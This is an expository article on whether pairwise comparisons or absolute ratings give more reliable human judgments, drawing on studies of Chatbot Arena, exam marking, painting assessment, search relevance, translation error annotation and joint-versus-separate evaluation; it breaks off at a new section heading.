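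*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) gives a general rule for the Bradley–Terry model, in which each compared pair is treated as an electrical resistor. Once every compared pair has enough comparisons, the relative error grows with the square root of the network's total resistance. A single link between two clusters therefore limits information about quality just as it would limit current.

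Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models, retires older models over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that retiring models can leave the comparison graph sparse or even disconnected. In its simulation, four models were ranked incorrectly when the graph was sparse, while a dense graph recovered the correct ranking.

The best pairs for measuring a gap are close in quality, but a reward model also has to learn which features of an answer matter. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, chose pairs by a formula that favors uncertain outcomes and varied features. With the same number of labels, this produced better reward models than choosing the most uncertain or the most lopsided pairs. Another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't capture any difficulty people have in judging close pairs.

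People may find some close comparisons easier than the statistical models assume. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. These versions differ in only a few details, so voters can concentrate on those. In Thurstone's terms, the errors in the two impressions are correlated and partly cancel. A single σ for all pairs therefore understates how much you learn from comparing versions of the same model.

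### Try both formats first

Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot. Before collecting the real data, give judges some items with known answers in both formats, estimate the two noise levels, and choose accordingly. To do this:

1. Collect ratings from the same mix of judges that the project will use, and calculate the variance of their errors. This is σc², and it should include differences in severity unless you plan to correct for them.
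2. Collect comparisons of pairs with known gaps, and find the σ that best explains how often the better item wins.
3. Time both formats, and compare σ²/σc² with the limit for your number of items and typical gaps.

Suppose ratings have an error variance of 1, and judges pick the better of two items half a point apart 69% of the time. Then σ is about 1, and so is the ratio. With many items and small gaps, comparisons give more accurate estimates than ratings for the same money if you pay per answer, but less accurate ones if you pay per item read.

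They suggest that a few samples are enough, which is optimistic. With 200 comparisons of such pairs, the ratio could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, a range that includes most of the limits that matter. Pairs about 1.5 noise units apart are much better for estimating σ, though worse for estimating the gap. Two hundred of those would give the ratio to within about 18% if the ratings determined σc² precisely. A team that still can't decide could use both formats. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) identify a simulated setting where a mixture beats either format alone.

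Known answers are harder to find for summaries than for distances, and agreement among judges can't replace them. One option is to create the differences on purpose, for example by removing an important fact from a good summary. *JudgmentBench* similarly uses outputs at set quality levels. To check whether annotators were simply rewarding length, the researchers also regenerated the worse output in 300 of the comparisons, reversing which one was longer.

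## Evidence from marking student work

Most of the Mechanical Turk tasks had right answers, and workers could judge each item quickly. Student essays are closer to the long, open-ended answers that developers ask labelers to judge. Since the 1990s, education researchers have tested whether examiners should compare essays instead of marking them one at a time. In England, one examiner usually marks each exam essay, so a student's grade can depend on how strict that examiner is.

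### From pairs of essays to a scale

Education researchers call the method comparative judgment. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A website shows a judge two pieces of work and asks a broad question, such as which is the better writing. Judges usually need no training or detailed criteria.
2. Several judges do this many times, with the website picking pairs at random. A common guideline is ten comparisons for each piece of work in the set, or 1,000 for 100 essays. Since each comparison involves two essays, each essay appears about 20 times.
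3. A computer fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every essay a score and a standard error.

The standard error of an essay's score is

1/√(Σ p(1 − p))

where p is the model's probability that the essay wins a particular comparison, and the sum covers all of its comparisons. Ten comparisons with evenly matched essays give a standard error of 0.63. Ten with essays that it beats 90% of the time give 1.05.

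Researchers then usually report the scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (variance of the scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the squared standard errors average 1, the SSR is 0.75. By this formula, three quarters of the spread comes from real differences between essays and the rest from error. The conventional threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.7.

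The SSR relies on the model's estimate of its errors. A more direct check is to split the judges at random into two groups, fit a separate scale to each group's choices, and correlate the two scales. Jones and Davies prefer this check, but it takes about twice as many judges and comparisons. They have occasionally found an SSR above 0.7 when the correlation between the two scales was below 0.7.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that reliability depended heavily on the number of comparisons. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took at least ten comparisons per piece of work.

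### Fifteen examiners and a simpler mark scheme

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested whether comparisons could replace ordinary marking of English Language essays from the GCSE, an exam that students in England take at about 16. In ordinary marking, an examiner matches the essay to written descriptions to choose a level for each of two skills, then picks an exact mark within each level.

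The researchers recruited 15 examiners to try three alternatives, each on a different set of 150 essays. In the first, the examiners compared pairs of essays. In the second, they put packs of ten essays in order. In the third, which the researchers call levels-only marking, ten of the examiners chose a level for each skill without giving an exact mark. Five examiners marked each essay this way.

To check validity, the researchers correlated the scores with the marks the same students had received for a similar essay in another exam. "Judgments" in the table is the number of times examiners marked an essay or included it in a pair or pack.

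| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Comparing pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparing pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
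| Comparing pairs | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Levels-only marking becomes more reliable when more markers' scores are averaged, without anyone making comparisons. The improvement is almost exactly what you would expect from averaging independent noise. If one marker's scores have reliability r, the average of n markers should have reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Starting from 0.63 for one marker, the formula predicts 0.77 for two markers and 0.89 for five, and the measured values were 0.78 and 0.90.

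Comparisons were also slow. Judging a pair took 3.65 minutes, a levels-only mark 3.13 and an ordinary mark 8.92. Three levels-only marks therefore took about as long as one ordinary mark. In the same time, comparing would provide only about five judgments per essay, with a reliability between 0.38 and 0.58. Comparisons eventually correlated slightly better with the second essay, but reaching 0.73 took 426 hours per 1,000 essays, while levels-only marking with four markers took 209.

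Walland and Benton warn against comparing reliabilities across methods, because the calculations and the score scales differ. For example, the packs of ten had the highest reliability in the table, but a correlation of only 0.64 with the second essay. The same set of essays also had the lowest correlation under ordinary marking, which may explain part of the gap.

The correlations are easier to compare, but the differences among the three new methods weren't statistically significant. Levels-only marking with at least three markers and comparisons at the full 18.7 judgments were the only ones that did significantly better than ordinary marking. The second essay was scored by ordinary marking, which might have put comparisons at a disadvantage, but follow-up work that scored it by comparison found no difference in the correlation.

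The timings leave out training and monitoring, which comparisons may need less of. They also don't show how widely examiners differed in speed. One examiner's median time per pair was 38 seconds, which is probably too short to read two handwritten essays in full, while another's was nearly six and a half minutes.

### Pupils who could compare but not rate

An experiment with schoolchildren suggests the opposite. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) asked 157 pupils aged 13 to 15, from three schools, to judge 24 answers to a question about fractions. Within each school, they randomly assigned pupils either to compare pairs of answers or to rate one answer at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. Both groups judged "understanding of fractions" without more detailed criteria.

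The researchers then scored the answers separately for each school. The average correlation between schools was 0.86 for scores from comparisons and −0.02 for average ratings. The pupils' comparisons also correlated at 0.85 with experts' comparisons, while their ratings correlated at 0.07 with one expert's ratings. The number of judgments can't explain this, since the pupils made 1,983 comparisons and 1,812 ratings.

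Differences in pupils' severity can't explain much of it either, since most pupils rated all or nearly all of the answers. Ordinary noise probably doesn't explain it, because each answer received more than 20 ratings per school. Even if two pupils' ratings correlated at only 0.1, the mean of 22 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.7 under the averaging formula. The pupils' ratings must have contained almost no shared information about quality, although pupils in the other group could judge quality well enough.

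Ratings are not usually this bad. Jones and Wheadon cite a meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch in which students' overall ratings, given without criteria, correlated on average at 0.72 with their tutors' marks. The expert's slider ratings also correlated at 0.70 with the experts' comparisons. Perhaps the slider confused the pupils, or they didn't take it seriously.

The researchers say they don't regard the slider as a proxy for other forms of peer marking. The experiment shows that comparing can work when rating fails completely, but the experiment is a poor guide to how large the difference usually is. Wheadon also works for No More Marking, the company whose website ran the experiment.

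### Comparing, or just more judges?

Comparative judgment collects more opinions about each essay than ordinary marking does, removes differences in severity between markers, and puts two essays side by side. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found a way to separate the effects of these three changes.

They had 150 GCSE essays that 17 examiners had each marked in full, and that other examiners had compared in pairs. For every real comparison, they took the marks that one of the 17 had given the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. This gave them a second set of "comparisons", with the same pairs and number of judgments, from people who had never compared the essays. They fitted the same kind of model to both sets, then correlated the scores from each with the students'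 English coursework marks and English Literature results.

| Source of the scores | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's scale use | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted and averaged | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| "Comparisons" rebuilt from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
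| Average of all 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The rebuilt comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones, so seeing two essays together apparently didn't help examiners judge them. Adjusting single marks for how examiners used the scale closed a third to a half of the gap between one mark and real comparisons. Adding a second marker closed the rest, in less time than the comparisons took. The marking times are rough because examiners estimated their own.

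This suggests a noise ratio (σ²/σc²) of about 2 for these examiners, higher than the Mechanical Turk data implied.

Comparisons are still simpler, because a judge's severity cancels out without any adjustment. *Benton and Gallacher* had credited much of the method's success to its statistical model. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* tests this by reanalysing published studies with raw scores instead of the model. This lowered reliability or validity in only about a fifth of cases.

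The result is similar for individual decisions. *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022) re-analyzed 20 datasets in which examiners had compared exam scripts (students' completed papers). For each pair, it checked whether the examiner's choice or the original marks agreed better with the students' results on other exam papers. The marks agreed better in 16 of the 20 datasets, even though different examiners had usually marked the two scripts, and differences in their severity should have put the marks at a disadvantage.

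The result of 16 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several datasets came from the same trials. The results on other papers also came from marking, so they may reward the same things as the original marks. Many of the comparisons involved papers from different years, so examiners had to allow for differences in difficulty. But marks usually did better even when both scripts came from the same exam session.

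Marks may do so well here because the examiners had a mark scheme. Gill notes that examiners in an earlier study by Gill and Bramley judged better when comparing, but they had to make their absolute judgments without a mark scheme. The pupils who used the slider didn't have one either. A mark scheme works much like shared anchors on a rating scale, so comparing pairs is likely to help more when judges have no mark scheme.

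### The dispute over psychology and validity

Supporters of comparative judgment often say that people are better at comparing things than at judging one thing alone. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) argues that the education literature has never properly supported this claim. That literature mostly cites Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming, without examining whether their work applies to essays.

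Thurstone's comparisons used things that people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples. A judge comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may instead judge each against an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to avoid. Laming argued that all judgments are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal". He concluded that examinations should use only questions that people can mark objectively.

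Kelly and colleagues also criticize the idea that comparative judgments are valid because they combine the views of experts. They point out that researchers rarely define "expert" and sometimes discard judges who disagree with the rest. They describe a study in which pupils and teachers compared reports of a chemistry experiment. The pupils valued factual recall and the teachers valued scientific explanation, yet both groups produced reliable scales (0.893 and 0.874). High reliability therefore doesn't show whose idea of quality a scale measures. Comparative judgment also leaves students without criteria to cite if they want to appeal a grade.

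In *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, Jones accepts some of this criticism. He agrees that researchers should say more clearly who counts as an expert, and that removing judges who disagree is hard to justify if validity rests on collective expertise. He also welcomes the criticism because supporters like him have written most of the literature.

He replies, though, that researchers have repeatedly tested the validity of comparative judgement in general. In one study, students' mathematics grades predicted their scores on a calculus question and their English grades didn't, which suggests that judges weren't just rewarding good writing. But Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, report that primary school pupils' writing skills did predict their mathematics scores. They agree that validity needs testing in each setting and deny that they ever assumed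 it.

Benton and Gallacher provide some independent support. Their comparison scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks. Given the reliability of the comparisons, the highest correlation they could have expected was 0.85, so the two methods were measuring nearly the same thing.

Jones's reply on the psychology is weaker. As evidence that comparing is more reliable, he cites the correlations of 0.86 and −0.02 from the experiment with pupils, but the researchers who ran it said that its rating condition doesn't represent other ways of marking without comparison. He makes a better case for comparisons in mathematics. Exam designers in that subject tend to choose short questions with definite answers because examiners can mark them consistently. Comparisons could let designers ask students to explain their reasoning, even if comparing would not improve the marking of questions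 that already have good mark schemes.

### When the choice of pairs inflates reliability

Comparing essays of very different quality provides little information, so some systems choose pairs adaptively, matching essays whose scores look similar so far. Adaptive pairing can make the SSR far too high.

For example, if judges compare 100 identical essays by tossing a coin, some essays will win every toss in the first few rounds. An adaptive system then pairs these essays with one another, and pairs the losing essays with one another. When one of the top essays wins again, its score rises more than it would after beating a random opponent, because its opponent also has a high estimated score. As the scores spread out, the SSR formula attributes much of the spread to quality. The standard errors also look small, because every pair is evenly matched according to the model's estimates.

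Bramley and Vitello compared adaptive and random pairing on the 150 essays that Benton and Gallacher later re-used. Adaptive pairing gave an SSR of 0.97, and random pairing gave 0.72. But the adaptive scores were slightly worse at predicting other results. They correlated 0.51 with coursework and 0.58 with Literature, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for the scores from random pairs. If the adaptive scores had really been that much more reliable, they should have predicted these results better.

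*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that, besides adaptive pairing, the SSR can be too high when judges hold different standards or when the essays differ little in quality. Based on simulations, it recommends 41 comparisons per item, roughly twice the usual guideline, though the number depends on the set of items. An SSR of 0.9 means little unless you know how the researchers chose the pairs, and a check with separate groups of judges is more convincing. Jones and Davies advise choosing pairs at random.

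### What judges do with a pair

Without a mark scheme, judges may be influenced by things the exam isn't meant to measure. Jones and Inglis report that, after one mathematics exercise, judges said untidy presentation had counted against an answer. Walland and Benton, citing Chambers and Cunningham, say that handwriting and similar features remain a concern.

Benton and Gallacher found that very short essays did badly and very long ones did no better than essays of average length, whether examiners compared them or marked them. Comparison therefore showed no more bias toward length than marking did, at least among experienced examiners.

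Judges may also not be comparing scripts at all. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, watched ten experienced examiners rank packs of four physical education scripts while thinking aloud. Although the examiners were told not to re-mark the scripts, seven consulted the mark scheme, and three added up marks for each script. One of those three ranked the totals without ever referring to another script. Only one of the ten judged purely by overall impression.

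The exam paper had many short questions, which probably encouraged the examiners to total marks, and being watched may have made them more thorough. But a judge who totals the marks for two scripts and picks the higher has done the work of marking both and reports only which is better. Leech and Chambers recommend training judges to decide holistically. That would save time, but Gill's results give little reason to expect more accurate decisions from examiners who already have a good mark scheme.

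## Evidence from annotating images, translations and text

Annotators make a wider range of judgments than examiners do. They may decide which of two paintings is better, how relevant a web page is to a search, how many errors a translation contains, or whether a comment is offensive enough to remove. Pairwise comparison works much better for some of these judgments than for others.

### Overall quality: fifteen experts and 150 paintings

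Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate and compare the same paintings. They recruited five specialists for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, and each specialist judged 50 paintings of that kind. The experts first gave each painting a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs on the same five aspects, with ties allowed.

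The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This corresponds to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Comparisons were also somewhat better at separating paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low tiers through discussion (92% against 86%).

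Those figures give comparisons an advantage, because each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each aspect but rated it only once. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement pair by pair. Agreement was still higher for the real comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) of 0.373, compared with 0.306 for the converted ratings.

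As in the Mechanical Turk tasks, converting the ratings removed differences in how harshly the experts scored, but rounding might explain some of the gap. An expert who spreads 50 paintings over five scores must give both paintings the same score in at least 18% of pairs, however well they can tell them apart. The experts also always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them by the time they compared them.

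Comparisons helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with color. Similarly, in exam marking, comparing seemed to help less when judges had clear criteria. But these experts had written descriptions of each score and reference paintings they could look at while rating, and they still used the scale very differently. One gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time.

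The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, or 7.2 hours per expert, while the ratings took 7 hours, or 28 minutes per expert. By the averaging formula from the exam research, nine experts' ratings should be about as reliable as five experts' comparisons, and would take about 4 hours in total instead of 36. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers probably collected more comparisons than they needed. When they used a model's judgments in place of the experts', the rankings stabilized well before 612 pairs. Even so, if more experts are available, asking them for ratings may be a faster way to get a reliable ranking.

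The researchers also needed ratings to give the results a meaningful scale. They chose a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, usually two each at levels 2, 3 and 4, and used them as anchors for the rest. They then calculated scores from the comparisons using both a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and Elo, the system that updates chess players' ratings after each game. With anchors, the two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without anchors, they differed by 0.28, even though the methods ranked the paintings in much the same order.

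### Single attributes: relevance and sentiment

Comparisons were also more consistent than ratings for search results. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages to assess the results of 51 searches. Depending on the search, they either rated each page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" or chose the more relevant of two pages, without being allowed to call a tie.

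When one assessor preferred one page to another, a second assessor agreed about 76% of the time. When the researchers inferred preferences from ratings, agreement was about 66%, but they had to break ties between equally rated pages at random, which lowers agreement. They calculated that comparisons would still produce more agreement if assessors could agree on 70% of the tied pairs, and that ratings would produce more if they could agree on over 80%. Agreement on tied pairs is unlikely to be that high, since it was only 76% across all pairs, including the easy ones. So comparisons probably do produce more agreement than ratings, though by less than ten percentage points.

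The median comparison took 2.87 seconds, and the median rating took 6.33. Comparisons were faster partly because the website kept the preferred page on the screen and replaced only the other one, so assessors usually had one new page to look at. When they saw a page for the first time, a comparison still took only 3.89 seconds.

Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, and comparing them all would cancel out the time saved on each judgment. But assessors who preferred page A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so a sorting procedure could skip most of the pairs. Assessors could also mark a page as "Bad", which removed it from later comparisons. Together, these shortcuts would cut the number of judgments to about 40. At the median speeds, those would take 115 seconds, compared with 95 seconds to rate all 15 pages.

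Some assessors could also say they "definitely" preferred a page. When one did, a second assessor also said "definitely" no more than a quarter of the time. Assessors used the stronger answer too inconsistently for it to add much information.

Best–worst scaling is another way to get more information from each answer. An annotator sees four items and picks the one with the most of some property and the one with the least. If A has the most and D the least, the answer orders five of the six pairs, all except B and C (*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, 2017). There are twelve possible answers, so each can carry up to 3.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two items.

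The scoring needs no statistical model. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) describes the usual rule, in which an item's score is the share of times people chose it as the best minus the share of times they chose it as the worst. If a word appears in eight sets, and annotators call it the most positive in five and the least positive in one, its score is 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5. The common guideline of using twice as many sets as there are items also gives eight appearances per item.

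Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods by having annotators judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were. For the same number of answers, best–worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores than a rating scale. The difference was larger with about five or fewer answers per term, which is typical of annotation projects. However, each best–worst answer covers four terms, so the same number of answers isn't the same amount of work, and the result may not hold for long texts.

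### Errors in translations

Translation researchers have changed their minds about comparison several times. Since 2006, the organizers of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, have tried several ways of having people evaluate competing systems:

1. In 2006, judges rated each translation on two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for how much of the meaning it kept.
2. In 2007, the organizers switched to ranking five translations at a time, because judges agreed better with one another and with themselves.
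3. In 2016, they adopted direct assessment, in which a judge gives one translation a score from 0 to 100.
4. In 2021, they introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Experts read each translation in context and mark every error with its type and severity, and the errors determine the score.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes some problems with ranking that direct scores avoid. Judges can't easily compare every system's translation of a long document at once. If they see only a few, a system that happens to face strong rivals will look worse than it is unless a statistical model corrects for this. You also can't tell from an average rank how good the translations are.

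But direct scores were noisy. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that these scores become reliable only with 15 or more judgments per translation. As machine translation improved, the scores also began to rank high-quality human translations below machine ones, so the organizers turned to experts and detailed error marking.

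Song and colleagues then tested whether experts mark errors better when they see two translations together. Professional translators judged translations of news stories in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and picking the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in every format. The first two rows of the table show Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa.

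| | Mark errors, one translation | Mark errors, two translations | Pick the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Picking the better translation hardly improved agreement. The only large gain came from marking errors side by side, and only for English to German. Annotators also marked errors much more consistently when they worked side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in both translations 68% of the time if they saw the two together, compared with 27% if they saw one at a time.

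Some of this improvement may not come from the format, because the single-translation marking took place in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Consistency also rose from 27% to 47% between translations that annotators never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations side by side sharpened the annotators' standards in general, but another year of practice could have had the same effect.

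The format made little difference to which of two systems was judged better. All three formats gave the same winner for nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth, the difference between the systems was not significant when annotators just picked the better translation. The researchers estimate that picking costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

### Scoring several translations together

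Zouhar and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both formats. Their annotators saw up to four Japanese translations of an English document, marked the errors in each, and scored it from 0 to 100. The last column is the average score across the ten systems, including a human translator.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Errors marked per passage | Average score |
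|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

The researchers recommend showing three translations at once, which took 31% less time than showing one and led to the least disagreement. But annotators marked about a fifth fewer errors, so they may have saved some of that time by checking less thoroughly. In Song and colleagues' study, annotators found more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations when they saw two at once. The evidence conflicts on whether seeing translations side by side helps people find errors, but it consistently helps them agree.

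In a smaller trial with one translation on the screen, more detailed descriptions of the scores, a tutorial and a scale with five-point steps reduced the average gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points. This 2.5-point reduction is nearly as large as the 3-point reduction from showing three translations instead of one.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of its largest changes for the year. Annotators then marked 561,481 errors in translations from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

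Even with this much data, an error count depends heavily on who counts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the passages that different people had marked as errors in the same translations. The overlap was at most 0.51, where 1 means identical markings. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found. A translation with two marked errors in one project may therefore be worse than one with five in another.

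### When "which is better?" is the wrong question

Comparisons show only relative quality, so they can't reveal that two translations of a medicine label both give the wrong dose. Counting the errors in each translation, or asking whether each one is acceptable, would reveal the problem.

Some projects add this question to the comparison. One example is the "Bad" button for search results, where assessors rated about 20% of the pages as bad. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) let listeners who compared synthetic voices answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The standard Bradley–Terry model can't represent either answer. Treating both as ties would erase the difference between them, so developers have to record separately which items people found unacceptable.

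When raters judge whether an item passes, their differing thresholds become a problem again. Two moderators may agree on which of two comments is more toxic but disagree on whether to remove either. In *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) tested whether comparisons could solve this by simulating 100 raters and 512 items. They classified the items either by a majority of three yes/no votes or by Elo scores from comparisons.

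Comparing items produced more accurate classifications when the raters' thresholds varied widely, even when both methods used the same number of answers. When raters instead differed in how toxic each item seemed to them, the two methods did about equally well until the researchers added more comparisons. Neither method removed a bias that raters shared, but majority voting could make it worse. If 60% of raters would call a harmless comment toxic because of the poster's profile picture, a majority of three raters will do so 65% of the time.

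The simulation made the task easier for comparisons, however, because the correct cutoff was always the average item. In practice, perhaps 5% of comments are toxic, and labeling every above-average comment as toxic would label half of all comments toxic. Comparisons can put comments in order, but someone still has to decide where in that order the toxic ones begin. The simulation also doesn't show that people classify more accurately by comparing. The researchers did have people compare 41 Twitter conversations by how much the participants disagreed, but that experiment tested only how many comparisons the method needs. They found that the number grows in proportion to N log N for N items, so going from 100 to 1,000 items would take about 15 times as many comparisons.

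A similar problem arises when scores have to be comparable across batches. A best–worst score of 0.5 means that a word is more positive than most of the others on its list, and the same word would score lower on a list of compliments. Ratings can also shift when the collection method changes. In the Japanese experiment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 80.7 when annotators saw two translations at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better than DeepSeek-V3 in all four layouts, scored only 80.4 when they saw one at a time. A team that combined those two batches would have wrongly ranked DeepSeek-V3 above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Batches can be compared safely only if they use the same layout and share some items.

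### Which format suits which task

The table includes the evidence from exam marking. A "Strong" rating would require several experiments that gave both formats equal judging time and checked the results against an independent measure of quality.

| What you need to know | Better format | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, with subjective criteria | Comparison, though ratings from more judges may cost less | Moderate: one experiment with matched judges and items, but very unequal time |
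| Overall quality, with a good mark scheme | Ratings from several judges | Moderate to strong: many sets of exam scripts, though nearly all from English exams |
| Relevance of search results | Comparison, with a way to reject bad pages | Moderate: six assessors, and the size of the advantage depends on ties |
| Strength of one attribute in short items | Best–worst scaling | Moderate: a large experiment, but equal numbers of answers were not equal work |
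| Which of two translation systems is better | Picking the better translation, which is cheaper | Moderate: the formats agreed on nine of ten pairs |
| What errors a translation contains | Error marking, preferably side by side | Moderate for better agreement, conflicting for finding more errors |
| Whether an item passes a threshold | Ratings or yes/no answers with shared anchors | Weak: mainly logic and one simulation |
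| Scores that hold across batches | Ratings with fixed anchors and a fixed layout | Moderate: comparisons alone can't set a scale, and two experiments show how scores shift |

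## How seeing two options together changes what people value

People who see A and B together may prefer A, even when people who see only B value it more highly than people who see only A value A. The statistical models so far do not allow for this reversal, because they treat ratings and comparisons as noisy measurements of the same latent quality. Under that assumption, enough ratings and enough comparisons would put any two items in the same order. When the reversal does occur, adding judges makes both results more certain but does not bring them into agreement.

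Psychologists call judging options side by side joint evaluation, and judging each one alone separate evaluation. Switching from ratings to comparisons usually changes both whether people see the options together and whether they answer with a number or by picking a winner, and either change can affect the result.

### A dictionary with a torn cover

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. Some students saw two dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, while others saw only one.

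| Dictionary | Price when students saw both | Price when students saw one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |

The $4 difference between the two groups of students who each saw only one dictionary could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between seeing one dictionary and seeing both was highly significant. All the students answered in dollars, so the change came from whether they saw one dictionary or both.

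Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw one dictionary therefore based their price mostly on the cover. Students who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they cared about that more than the cover.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) tested what makes an attribute easy to evaluate. The researchers asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam, and some were told more than others about other scores.

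| What the student knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without any other information, students rated the four applicants almost the same. Knowing the average let them separate good scores from bad ones, and knowing the range let them tell all four applicants apart.

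Telling people the range of an attribute can remove a reversal between seeing one option and seeing two. In one of Hsee's experiments, one CD player had less distortion and the other held more discs. People who saw only one player offered more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), while people who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion ($228 against $204). Hsee then told other participants the range of distortion among players on the market. With this information, people who saw only one player also offered more for the one with less distortion ($222 against $177).

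Shared anchors on a rating scale can therefore help judges notice an attribute they would otherwise ignore, as well as reduce differences in severity. Experience probably helps in the same way. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because people who judge items one after another remember the earlier ones. A labeler who has rated fifty summaries has a much better idea of what a good summary looks like than a student who has seen one dictionary has of a good dictionary.

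In some cases, joint evaluation is clearly right. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more, which makes sense because it included the same 24 pieces and so could not leave anyone worse off.

### Hiring one candidate at a time

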